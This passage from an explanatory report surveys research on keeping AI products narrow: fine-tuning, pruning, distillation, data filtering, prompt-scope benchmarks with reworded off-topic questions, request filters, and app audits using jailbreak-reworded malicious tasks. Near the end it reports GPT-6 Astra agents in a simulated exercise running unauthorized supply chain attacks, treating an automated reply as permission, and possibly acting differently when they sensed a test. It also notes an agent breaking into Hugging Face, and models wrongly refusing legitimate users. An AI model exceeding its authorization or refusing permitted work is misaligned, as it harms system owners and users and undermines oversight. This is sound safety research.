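Studies of full-sized language models have confirmed part of this account. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to pick out names and similar items in text, a job about as routine as the door's. Their scores on tests of common sense, school mathematics, truthfulness and general knowledge mostly changed by between −4.33% and +3.04%. On one reading test, their scores rose by 25 to 45 points, apparently because the models had become better at finding the exact name that answered a question. *From Insight to Action* (2026) reports similar results for fine-tuning on mathematics, summarizing or translation, after which general scores typically stayed within −3% and +1% of the original. A model fine-tuned in this way to run a lock would probably keep most of its knowledge of physics.

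Other models lose much of their general ability. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the general models they came from and found that general scores had fallen by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Before one model was fine-tuned for nutrition, it acknowledged that unrelated queries were not about food 99.6% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 10.7% of the time. A lock with the same fault might treat a question about satellites as one about a parcel delivery.

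The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. The name-finding study used standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, while the nutrition example concerns whether a model still follows instructions that its new training didn't cover. *CapTrack* (2026) reviewed earlier work on forgetting and concluded that most of it covers only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in use and is heavily biased towards stored facts. Reports that a model's general abilities are intact are therefore usually based on only a handful of tests.

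A model can also score badly on a task when its file still contains the ability to do it. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned eight models to imitate human thinking and found that scores on grade-school arithmetic problems fell significantly in six of them. It used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model's numbers and trains a small add-on. Deleting the add-on restores the original model exactly, including its arithmetic. If a lock maker used LoRA and stored the add-on separately, a thief who took the lock could recover the original model's skill at arithmetic, even if the model had done badly at sums when tested at the door.

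### What decides how much a model loses

One factor is model size. In the study of human thinking, the smallest model in one family, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost 25 points on the arithmetic problems, while the 14-billion-parameter model lost 12. The researchers suggest that a larger network has room for both the old skills and the new one, whereas a small network loses some of the old skills when it learns the new one.

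Overlap between the old skills and the new job also matters. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that whether a model kept getting a fact right during fine-tuning depended mainly on whether the new training reinforced it. Door requests would exercise names, dates and several languages but never orbital mechanics, so orbital mechanics is among the abilities most likely to erode.

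Training for one task can take a long time to erode other abilities, however. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked models that connect pictures with words as they trained on bird photographs. In one representative run, the model's ability on a second collection, which it wasn't training on, peaked after about 20 passes through the data. Its ability on the bird photographs kept improving until about pass 75. The version chosen for use came from pass 60, so it had already lost some of its wider skill. The median loss after the peak was small, between 1.21 and 1.71 points depending on the method.

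A final factor is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. In the letter-counting experiments, the old skill faded from the network's internal values only when Jain and colleagues used the larger of two learning rates and the model had little practice at the new task. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) attributes most forgetting to text that the model predicts badly. The risk is greatest early in fine-tuning, when the model's errors are large. The paper's method, FINCH, takes smaller steps when the error is high, and it reduced forgetting without making the models worse at their new tasks.

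A lock maker has good reasons to use gentle methods like these. The door's model must handle Portuguese and vague talk about boilers, and the 19 fine-tuned models tended to lose multilingual understanding, among other abilities. But a method that protects the model's Portuguese will probably also protect its knowledge of orbital mechanics. Long, rough training of a small model might destroy more of the overhang, but nobody would control what else it destroyed.

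### Cutting skills out of a trained network

A more direct approach is pruning, which means deleting parts of a network. If orbital mechanics occupied its own set of neurons, the maker could remove them and leave everything else alone.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested how close real networks come to this. They gave each neuron, or other removable part g, a score for how much the wanted task depends on it:

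s(g) = |average of (L − L without g)|

Here L is the network's error on an example, and the average is over examples of the wanted task. They then deleted parts in order of score, lowest first.

The researchers began with small networks that had learned to solve two separate families of puzzles, and tried to remove one skill while keeping the other. They deleted as many neurons as they could without ruining the wanted skill, but after a little extra training the networks often still had some of the unwanted one. How entangled the two skills were depended on the random numbers each network started from.

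Skills spread out like this because ordinary training rewards right answers regardless of which neurons produce them, so it does nothing to keep skills apart. A network may also need to represent more features of the world than it has neurons, in which case several features have to share each neuron. Deleting one neuron then slightly damages many skills without removing any of them.

Extra training with a penalty helped. Michaud and colleagues continued to train the networks on the wanted task, but now minimized

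average error + λ × Σ √(sum of squared weights in g)

where the Σ adds up the parts, a weight is one of the network's adjustable numbers, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Every part still in use adds to the total, so training tends to shut down the ones that the wanted task can do without. In the puzzle networks, the researchers could then prune much further, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

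Their results for larger systems are less informative about overhangs. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta with about a billion parameters, to predict only Python code, and then retrained it briefly. This took less data than training a new network of the same size and quality. After some retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts with the lowest scores, so the scores didn't identify separate "Python neurons", if the network had any.

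The researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, so these experiments can't show whether pruning removed other knowledge, such as Roman history. They also pruned a network to recognize even handwritten digits but didn't test whether it could still recognize odd ones. They acknowledge both omissions.

Pruning can also harm a model's performance on its intended task before it removes the overhang. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) pruned language models that control household devices. Removing 10% of a conventional model reduced accuracy by less than 0.6% in seven of eight combinations of model and method. With deeper cuts, the models still chose roughly the right kind of action but lost the details needed to carry it out, and some eventually refused almost every request. For example, a heavily pruned model that controls a lock might still recognize a request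 to let someone in but fail to connect "Thursday" with today's date.

A low score after pruning may not mean that the model has lost the ability being tested. A pruned model might still be able to solve orbital transfer problems, but less reliably. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) recommends asking which problems a pruned model can still solve and how many attempts it needs.

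### Starting again with a fresh network

A maker who can't remove a network's other skills could try training a new network on door requests alone. But Michaud and colleagues found that a network may not learn a task when trained only on that task. They gave networks a row of 64 zeros and ones and asked whether the number of ones in 16 particular positions was odd or even, without saying which positions mattered. None of the 40 networks trained on this task alone learned it within two billion examples.

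They then mixed in four easier tasks, each of which asked the same question about 4 of the 16 positions. Now 27 of the 40 networks learned the hard task. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose 4. A network that already has the four small answers only needs to combine them. (Networks don't work through the possibilities one at a time, but the numbers give an idea of the difference.)

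So a network may be unable to learn a narrow skill if it trains on nothing else. Michaud and colleagues describe their puzzle as contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars work without being trained on large amounts of text. Understanding visitors probably resembles the puzzle more than driving does, because it requires so much general knowledge.

Distillation avoids some of this difficulty. A new network, the student, is trained to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student benefits from what the teacher has already learned, because the teacher's outputs contain more information than correct answers alone. The question for an overhang is whether the student also acquires the teacher's other skills.

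Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether training for one task removes other abilities. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs.

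All three models now behaved as if they had never learned Korean. But when the researchers began to teach them Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the others. The fresh network learned at about the same rate as the model that had only read English. The researchers got the same result for arithmetic, where the aim was to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division.

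Lee and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence in this area that models with identical behavior can have different abilities. A tester who could only ask questions could not tell the three models apart. The result also suggests that a skill can remain in a network's weights long after it has disappeared from the outputs, and that training a new network to copy those outputs does not transfer the skill.

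In practice, a developer who wants to remove a skill doesn't have a perfect model to copy. The usual substitute is unlearning, further training meant to remove a particular skill or body of knowledge from an existing model. Because much unlearning has proved reversible, Lee and colleagues first applied it to a model and then distilled the result into a fresh network. The new networks relearned the skill much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the material.

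Training a whole new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

θ(new) = (1 − α) θ(unlearned) + αβN

Here θ is all the numbers in the model, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to discard. When α is 0 nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1 the model becomes a fresh random network. Distillation then restores the wanted skills. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing.

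The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model about 20 times as large. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they used too little data to repair the model, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training.

For the lock, the simplest version would be to distill a large general model into a small new one, using only requests made at doors. The student would never be trained on anything the teacher produced about orbits, so it should be close to narrow. But the Python experiments suggest that pruning an existing model needs less data than distilling a new one. The maker would therefore have to choose between pruning, which may leave much of the overhang in place, and distillation, which probably removes most of it.

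### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Because large developers control the original training, they can also remove a subject from the text before training begins.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biology with possible links to weapons out of the training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. For the most strictly filtered model, they dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8.4% of the documents in the main training text. They made up the difference by training on the remaining text slightly more than once. The filtered models did about as well as chance on questions about the filtered topic that required completing an answer rather than picking one from a list. Their general scores did not noticeably change.

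Even after up to 10,000 steps of further training on the topic, with about 300 million tokens of text, the filtered models still performed well below the unfiltered one. Models with safeguards added after training could withstand less than a tenth as much further training. However, filtering removed only the knowledge, and the filtered models could still answer questions about a relevant passage if someone put it in the prompt. In the lock example, a network connection would therefore restore much of the missing ability.

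Filtering whole documents is crude because a subject can appear in documents about other things. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English training text, apparently from French phrases quoted in it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They chose to remove medicine, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

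The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but did not get noticeably worse at biology, other sciences or the humanities. Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, which is encouraging for applying the method to commercial models, though the largest of these are far bigger than any that Rathi and Radford trained.

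Filtering depends on accurate labels, which are hard to get. One classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the harm from labeling errors. They reserved a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labeled as being on that subject could change only the reserved part, and text labeled as safe ran through the network with that part switched off. After training, they set the reserved part to zero. Unlabeled text about the subject also tended to collect there, so the method could tolerate documents that the labelers had missed.

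In a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, this method balanced forgetting biology and keeping everything else better than filtering did. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology to normal took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. The method slowed the learning of everything else by 6%.

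The method has to start early in training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried something similar with an already trained mixture-of-experts model, a network divided into many parts, only a few of which work on any given token. Sending new text on the unwanted subject to removable parts did not affect the knowledge already in the old parts, so the researchers had to add two more mechanisms to move it.

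Most of these methods remove one subject from a general model, but a lock maker would want to remove everything except one skill. A lock built on Rathi and Radford's filtered model would lack medical knowledge, but it could still write essays or explain geology. To make a narrow lock by filtering, someone would have to remove almost all the training text that isn't about doors, and a network couldn't learn to understand visitors from what remained. Filtering is therefore a good way to remove a specific dangerous capability, but it would not shrink the overhang much.

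### From toy tasks to commercial products

Most of the networks in these experiments are tiny by commercial standards. The largest one trained from scratch had 6.9 billion parameters, and some of the clearest results come from networks that count letters.

Toy networks are useful for showing that something can happen, and why. Jain and colleagues chose them because nobody has a full list of what a large language model can do or what text it has seen, which makes it hard to prove that the model had a given ability before fine-tuning and kept it afterward. They had this information for their letter-counting networks. Similarly, Lee and colleagues knew that their comparison model had never trained on Korean. A single such experiment is enough to refute the claim that a model that no longer shows an ability must have lost it.

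Toy networks are a poor guide to how often training for one task removes other abilities, or how much it removes. Nobody can estimate from the 5 to 15 neurons of the letter-counting wrapper how much of a commercial model's knowledge of physics would survive a month of training on door requests. Real fine-tuning also varies much more than the experiments do, as the spread between a few percent and 33 points shows.

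Larger models lost less of their arithmetic ability in fine-tuning, so a product built on a very large model probably keeps more of its overhang than the small models in the experiments did. But that trend comes from one study, whose largest model had 14 billion parameters. Many simple products will also use small models, which have fewer capabilities to begin with and seem to lose them more easily.

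Michaud and colleagues raise the question of whether a large model's general ability is a collection of separate skills or comes mostly from a single method that the model applies to everything. If the skills are separate, engineers should eventually be able to extract one without the others. But if the model relies mostly on one method, the part that understands the visitor and the part that computes the orbit would largely be the same, and pruning could not separate them.

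Until someone settles this, a maker who says that fine-tuning has made a product narrow should have to show it. An answer of "stay shut" to a question about orbits is not enough. A better test is the ratio between the amounts of training that this model and an untrained network need to learn another task, but measuring it requires access to the model's file, which a company that rents its model through an API usually lacks.

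## Experiments on whether instructions keep a general model to its task

A company that rents its model through an API can write a system prompt but can't prune the network or filter its training data. In many simple products, only the prompt makes the system narrow. The visitor who worked out an orbital transfer by watching the door's bolt could do so only because the model answered questions about orbits, even though its instructions covered only residents and deliveries. Several experiments have measured how often models go outside their instructions in this way.

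### Twenty-one assistants and 3,351 irrelevant questions

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) turned each language model they tested into 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a bank's helper and a scheduler for medical appointments, by changing only the system prompt. Each prompt described the assistant's role, listed what it should and shouldn't handle, gave rules for resisting attempts to override the instructions, supplied a stock reply for anything out of scope and showed examples of good answers and refusals. Many real products probably use less thorough prompts.

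The researchers took 3,351 out-of-scope questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam used to test models' general knowledge. The questions covered subjects such as anatomy, accounting and astronomy. Each model received them in plain form and in versions reworded to look relevant to the assistant's job. Another language model checked the reworded questions and found that 98.55% still asked for the same thing. For the in-scope test, each assistant got 50 questions that three people all agreed were part of its job. The researchers ran everything in English, Chinese and Hindi on 20 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), and tested six closed models in English.

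In their introduction, Lei and colleagues report that models failed to detect 12.24% of the plain out-of-scope questions and 70.72% of the reworded ones. These figures cover only three of the 20 models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B. The 70.72% figure also seems to be a mistake, because the results table shows that these three models failed to refuse 82.96% of the reworded questions on average, and 70.72 is the difference between 82.96 and 12.24. The models also differed widely on the plain questions, with Qwen-3 235B missing fewer than 1% and Llama-3.3 70B missing 30%.

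An assistant that doesn't refuse may still give a wrong answer, so the researchers also measured accuracy for five models. The models answered between 81% and 85% of the exam questions correctly in the original wording and between 67% and 71% in the wording for the bank's helper, so most of the spare knowledge remained usable.

### How the score works

An assistant that refuses everything would pass the out-of-scope test perfectly and be useless. Lei and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of result in one score. If A is the percentage of in-scope questions that the assistant accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates on plain and reworded out-of-scope questions, then

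score = 2AR / (A + R)

The score is the harmonic mean of A and R, which stays low if either number is low. Llama-3.1 8B accepted 99.52% of in-scope questions but refused only 25.47% of the plain out-of-scope questions and 1.62% of the reworded ones. R is therefore 13.545, and the score is 2 × 99.52 × 13.545 / (99.52 + 13.545), or 23.84. A simple average of A and R would be about 57, which is far too high for an assistant that answers nearly everything.

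These are some of the English results, in percent except for the score:

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain out-of-scope refused | Reworded out-of-scope refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
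| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |

Mistral 24B scored only two points higher than Qwen-3 235B, but the two models made different kinds of errors. Qwen accepted almost every proper question but also let through most of the reworded ones. Mistral stopped three quarters of the reworded questions but also refused more than a quarter of the proper ones. A maker who chose by score alone would pick Mistral, which would be a poor choice for a front door unless the building could tolerate a lock that rejects one resident in four.

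Lei and colleagues conclude that all the models they evaluated are "highly operationally unsafe". This description fits most of the open models but is hard to reconcile with the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which were above 97. They argue that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for operational safety, and show ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answering an out-of-scope programming question after further rewording.

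A determined visitor can keep trying. Claude Opus 4.1 failed to refuse 4.76% of the reworded questions. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 62% of the time. The true figure could be much lower, since a model may refuse some questions no matter how often someone asks them. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may be a poor guide to the models companies now rent.

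Larger models generally did better, but not always. Qwen-3 8B scored 79.28, slightly more than the 235-billion-parameter version. The very small models did badly. Qwen-3 1.7B refused only 18.53% of the plain questions and fewer than 1% of the reworded ones. The cheap chips that might one day go into household appliances would run models of about this size. Such models know less beyond their task, but they also seem less able to keep to a prompt.

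Lei and colleagues also ran seven Qwen-3 models in a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They report that thinking made models worse at refusing, and the English scores fell in five of the seven. But the 30B model's score rose from 65.10 to 88.64, well above the two models they call the strongest. Thinking seems to have a large effect, but whether it helps or hurts varies between models.

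### Longer prompts and reminders

Lei and colleagues tested the effect of longer instructions by cutting their system prompts into eight paragraphs and adding them one at a time. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18.38% of the plain out-of-scope questions with only the first paragraph and 84.64% with six, but only 70.69% with all eight. Mistral 24B refused 6.76% of the reworded out-of-scope questions with one paragraph and 83.86% with six, but it also turned away more legitimate users, as its acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 90.57% to 78.04% over the same range.

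A reminder after the user's question sometimes helped much more. The researchers appended a line telling the model to disregard the text above it, focus on the system prompt and then respond. Llama-3.3 70B's score rose from 53.92 to 94.99. It refused 85.43% of the reworded questions, up from 4.21%, and still accepted 98.29% of the in-scope ones. So the model could already tell the two kinds of question apart, but without the reminder it mostly didn't act on the difference. Qwen-3 30B improved by nearly 27 points.

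The same line made other assistants perform worse. The share of in-scope questions that Gemma-3 27B accepted fell from 73.71% to 37.14%, and its score dropped by almost 13 points. In Hindi, Mistral 24B's acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 66.57% to 18.57%. The researchers also tried having the model restate each question in its shortest form before responding. This raised GPT-5's score from 89.04 to 92.17 and Llama-3.3 70B's by 23 points, but it too lowered Gemma's. Reminders are easy to add and well worth trying, as long as the product's maker tests them on the exact model and in every language its users speak.

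### Whether a harmless answer means lost control

Lei and colleagues write that an agent "has fundamentally lost control" if it answers a forbidden but harmless question. They treat such an answer as a sign that the model's safeguards against dangerous requests may be failing too.

The paper's best evidence is a follow-up experiment with the personnel assistant, in which one off-topic answer made others more likely. Each of five models first received a reworded out-of-scope question that it was likely to answer, and then the other out-of-scope questions. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.60% to 52.99% on the plain questions and from 68.92% to 2.79% on the reworded ones.

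Two of the five models, however, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral 24B, still refused about 99% of the plain questions, although their refusals of reworded ones fell by 51 and 64 points. These two had hardly lost control in general. It seems more likely that the models were continuing the pattern of the conversation so far, as language models usually do.

The follow-up questions were also exam questions, so the experiment didn't test whether the models would answer dangerous ones. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the rule about sticking to personnel matters exists only in the prompt, so a model could easily break that rule and still refuse dangerous requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku would be a good test case, because it answered 92% of the plain off-topic questions. If Lei and colleagues are right, it should also have been unusually willing to help with dangerous requests, but they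 didn't measure this.

One could go further and argue that these answers do no harm, and that OffTopicEval penalizes assistants for being useful. A bank customer who asks about the chambers of the heart and gets a correct reply is slightly better off, and the bank has spent a fraction of a cent on computing. Refusals do inconvenience users, including the people Mistral turned away.

This objection seems right for questions about anatomy, but it fails for a product described in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026). The product is an assistant inside a clinical research platform that is meant to explain how to configure the software. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, even a medically correct answer could breach regulations, professional norms or the institution's own policies, because the harm comes from who is giving the advice and in what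 role.

The maker of a configuration assistant can't list every forbidden question in advance, so the prompt excludes everything except configuration. The same instruction must therefore block both a harmless question about the heart's chambers and a harmful request for a treatment. If the assistant answers the harmless question, the maker learns, without anyone being harmed, that the instruction can't be relied on to block the harmful one. The measurements support this conclusion, which is much weaker than a claim that the maker has lost control of the assistant.

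### Medical advice in an emergency

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested instructions of this kind in a medical setting. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act as a doctor's office support tool that had no authorization from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. The instructions allowed the models to offer information to support a professional's judgment, but not to replace or direct it. They also warned against giving a specific diagnosis or treatment in a time-critical emergency.

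Each conversation had three steps. The researchers asked for routine preventive advice, then described an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally added a plea from a desperate intern who didn't know what to do. They repeated this five times in each of five medical settings, for a total of 25 conversations per model.

Every final answer on preventive care stayed within the rules. Llama-3 began to break them in four conversations, but a refusal then replaced the text on the screen, probably because a separate filter had caught the violation. GPT-4 gave a specific diagnosis or treatment in every emergency conversation, and Llama-3 did so in 52% of them. After the intern's plea, the figures were 80% for GPT-4 and 36% for Llama-3.

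The researchers repeated the experiment with 48 examples of permitted and forbidden output, taken word for word from the regulator's guidance. The overall rates in the emergencies did not change. After the plea, GPT-4's rate fell to 68% and Llama-3's rose to 76%. There were so few conversations, with each setting repeated five times, that the sizes of these changes don't mean much, but the examples clearly didn't fix the problem.

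The advice was medically appropriate. Some of it, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, is what any informed bystander should do, and many people would prefer a tool that breaks its rules at that moment. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the models were dangerous. It does show that a model can follow an instruction in routine use and then break it in exactly the situation the instruction names. A maker who had tested only the preventive questions would have found no violations.

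Both models are now old. The researchers seem to have typed their instructions into ordinary chat windows, and a model might follow a developer's system prompt more closely. Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of prompting could have worked better. But most of the violations came after a direct request, so the result doesn't depend on tricking the models.

### Filters that check the request first

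A maker can also put a check in front of the model instead of relying on the model to follow instructions. The check has to detect out-of-scope requests, and there is no complete list of everything a lock shouldn't discuss. But the maker does have plenty of examples of what is in scope.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built a filter that learns only from in-scope text. A language model processes text in stages called layers. At each layer, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's internal values into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often interpret these features as concepts, such as "business acquisitions". The filter keeps the ten strongest features at each layer and learns which features tend to follow them at the next.

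It does this by counting. Let C(i, j) be the number of in-scope texts in which feature i is among the top ten at one layer and feature j is among the top ten at the next. The estimated chance that j follows i is

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

where N(i) is the sum of C(i, j) over every j, D is the number of features (about 16,000) and α is a small constant that keeps the chance of an unseen pair above zero. For a new text, the filter averages −log p over all the pairs of active features and all the layers. A high average means that the model is processing the text in a way that is unusual for the product's own subject.

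Shaheen and Mendelson tried this on two of Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They compared it with an existing method that also needs only in-scope text but requires a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on that text. A practical measure is how many in-scope texts each filter wrongly rejects when it is set to catch 95% of out-of-scope texts.

When the in-scope texts were messages from online discussion groups and the out-of-scope texts were film reviews, the new filter rejected 62% of in-scope texts with the smaller model and 34% with the larger one. The fine-tuned comparison rejected under 2% with either model. The new filter did better when the in-scope and out-of-scope texts were similar in style. When one category of news was in scope and three others were not, it rejected 3% to 51% of in-scope texts with the smaller model, depending on the category, while the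 comparison rejected 67% to 80%. On requests to a voice assistant, where playing music was in scope and checking the weather was not, both methods rejected about 15% of in-scope requests with the smaller model.

Both did poorly on CLINC150, a collection of requests in 150 narrow categories, from banking to mechanical instructions. With the smaller model, the new filter rejected 83% of in-scope requests and the comparison rejected 56%. With the larger model, the figures were 48% and 64%. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features so coarse that many different requests activate the same ones. The medical tool's rule would probably have the same problem, because permitted background information and a forbidden directive can both be about sepsis.

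Some of the apparent mistakes are more forgivable. A filter trained on business news accepted an article about Intel's profits that was labelled as technology in the collection. The lock's maker would have similar difficulty deciding whether a visitor who asks it what day it is has gone off topic.

A false rejection rate of 15% is too high for a filter that blocks requests outright, though it might be acceptable on a help page that can pass doubtful requests to a person. The filter also needs access to the model's internal values, which most rented models don't provide. The tests used ordinary texts that nobody had reworded to look relevant, so the experiments don't show how the filter would perform on the questions that OffTopicEval's assistants handled worst.

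A company that rents its model can use a simpler screen. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example at the RCSB Protein Data Bank, which helps run the world's archive of protein structures. Its staff received about 19,000 messages in 2025 from scientists submitting their data. The help desk runs on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Before it searches the archive's documents for an answer, it makes a separate call to the same model to label the message as on or off topic. The screen accepts ordinary greetings and questions about submitting structures, checking them and the methods of structural biology. It declines sales pitches, job applications and spam.

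The system prompt is a second layer of protection if an irrelevant message gets past the screen. It lists eleven kinds of forbidden content and instructs the model to say when the documents don't contain an answer. The help desk also keeps only the last three exchanges of a conversation in memory, so one off-topic answer can't influence later ones for long.

This is a sensible design, partly because the screening call only has to decide one question and doesn't also have to satisfy a visitor. But the screen is itself a general model following an instruction, so a question reworded to resemble one about protein structures could fool it for the same reason it could fool the assistant behind it. The list of what the screen declines suggests that the designers mostly had stray messages in mind, and it probably doesn't need to be perfect for those.

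### Agents and the limits of their authorization

So far, leaving the task has meant writing about the wrong subject. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a series of actions, can also leave its task by acting on a system that nobody authorized it to touch. So its instructions have to specify which systems it may act on as well as its subject.

Before OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether instructions would keep it to its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the agents worked on a security exercise inside a simulation, so they could not reach any live system. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. Astra completed an unauthorized supply chain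 attack, which puts harmful code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

AISI then reworded the instructions so that they explicitly limited the exercise to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgment and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

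These percentages don't estimate how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary use. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which presumably made an unusual approach more likely. With the classifiers off, AISI was also testing the underlying model, not the product OpenAI sells. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. However, agents have broken into real systems during tests, as OpenAI's did at the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

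OpenAI's own results put the models in the opposite order. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives figures from an OpenAI test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0.0%.

Both results can be correct. OpenAI built its test after the Hugging Face break-in to look for the kind of behavior that had led to it. A developer can fix a known failure without fixing others, and AISI seems to have found a different one. AISI warns that a full assessment also requires spotting failures that earlier models never showed, which it calls an open problem. So a score of 0.0% on one test is good news about the situation tested, but it can't establish that an agent will respect its limits elsewhere.

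In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico connects the decision to the kind of behavior that AISI had found. OpenAI shelved the release even though it could still have put filters around the model.

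Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that OpenAI's later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. That network was the assigned target, so the result is evidence of the model's skill, but not of whether it would have left other systems alone.

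## What surveys, usage data and incidents show about products in service

Researchers wrote the instructions for OffTopicEval's assistants, and AISI ran GPT-6 Astra inside a simulation. When a product is in public use, whoever built it writes the instructions, perhaps quickly, and strangers make the requests. Evidence about such products comes from companies' statistics about their customers, press reports of failures, and audits of many apps at once, but only the audits come close to measuring a capability overhang.

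### An audit of 199 popular apps

*Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) examined four marketplaces for apps built on language models. The largest is OpenAI's GPT Store, where customers publish their own versions of ChatGPT. The others are ByteDance's Coze, Baidu's AgentBuilder, and Poe, an independent site whose apps can use models from many companies. A typical app is a shared model with a system prompt and sometimes reference documents or a few tools. Its developer may not have written any code.

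The researchers describe this as a reversal of the developer's job. A conventional program does only what it was programmed to do, whereas an app built on a general model starts with everything the model can do, so much of the developer's work is to restrict it. To find out how well developers do this, Zhang and colleagues selected the 50 most popular apps on each platform, which together served 47% to 73% of the platform's users. Of these 200 apps, 199 were still available for testing.

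They sorted the apps into 20 categories, such as law, weather, travel and music. For each category, they collected five questions that apps of that kind suggest to users and chose five more written by GPT-4o. They then gave each app tasks from other categories and ten common-knowledge questions, such as how many seasons there are in a year. GPT-4o also judged whether the app had completed each task. Because categories overlap, and answering weather questions is close to a travel app's purpose, the researchers counted an app as exceeding its purpose only if it could do tasks from at least 15 categories.

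By this standard, 144 of the 199 apps, or 72%, could do work well outside their purpose. The results for each platform were as follows:

| Platform | Apps tested | Did tasks from 15 or more categories | Answered common-knowledge questions | Completed a malicious task reworded to defeat safeguards | Completed a plainly worded malicious task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 50 | 49 | 50 | 46 | 0 |
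| Coze | 50 | 35 | 46 | 47 | 13 |
| AgentBuilder | 49 | 33 | 42 | 47 | 0 |
| Poe | 50 | 27 | 34 | 38 | 4 |

(The paper's text gives the 33 to Poe and the 27 to AgentBuilder, the reverse of its own table. The total is the same either way.)

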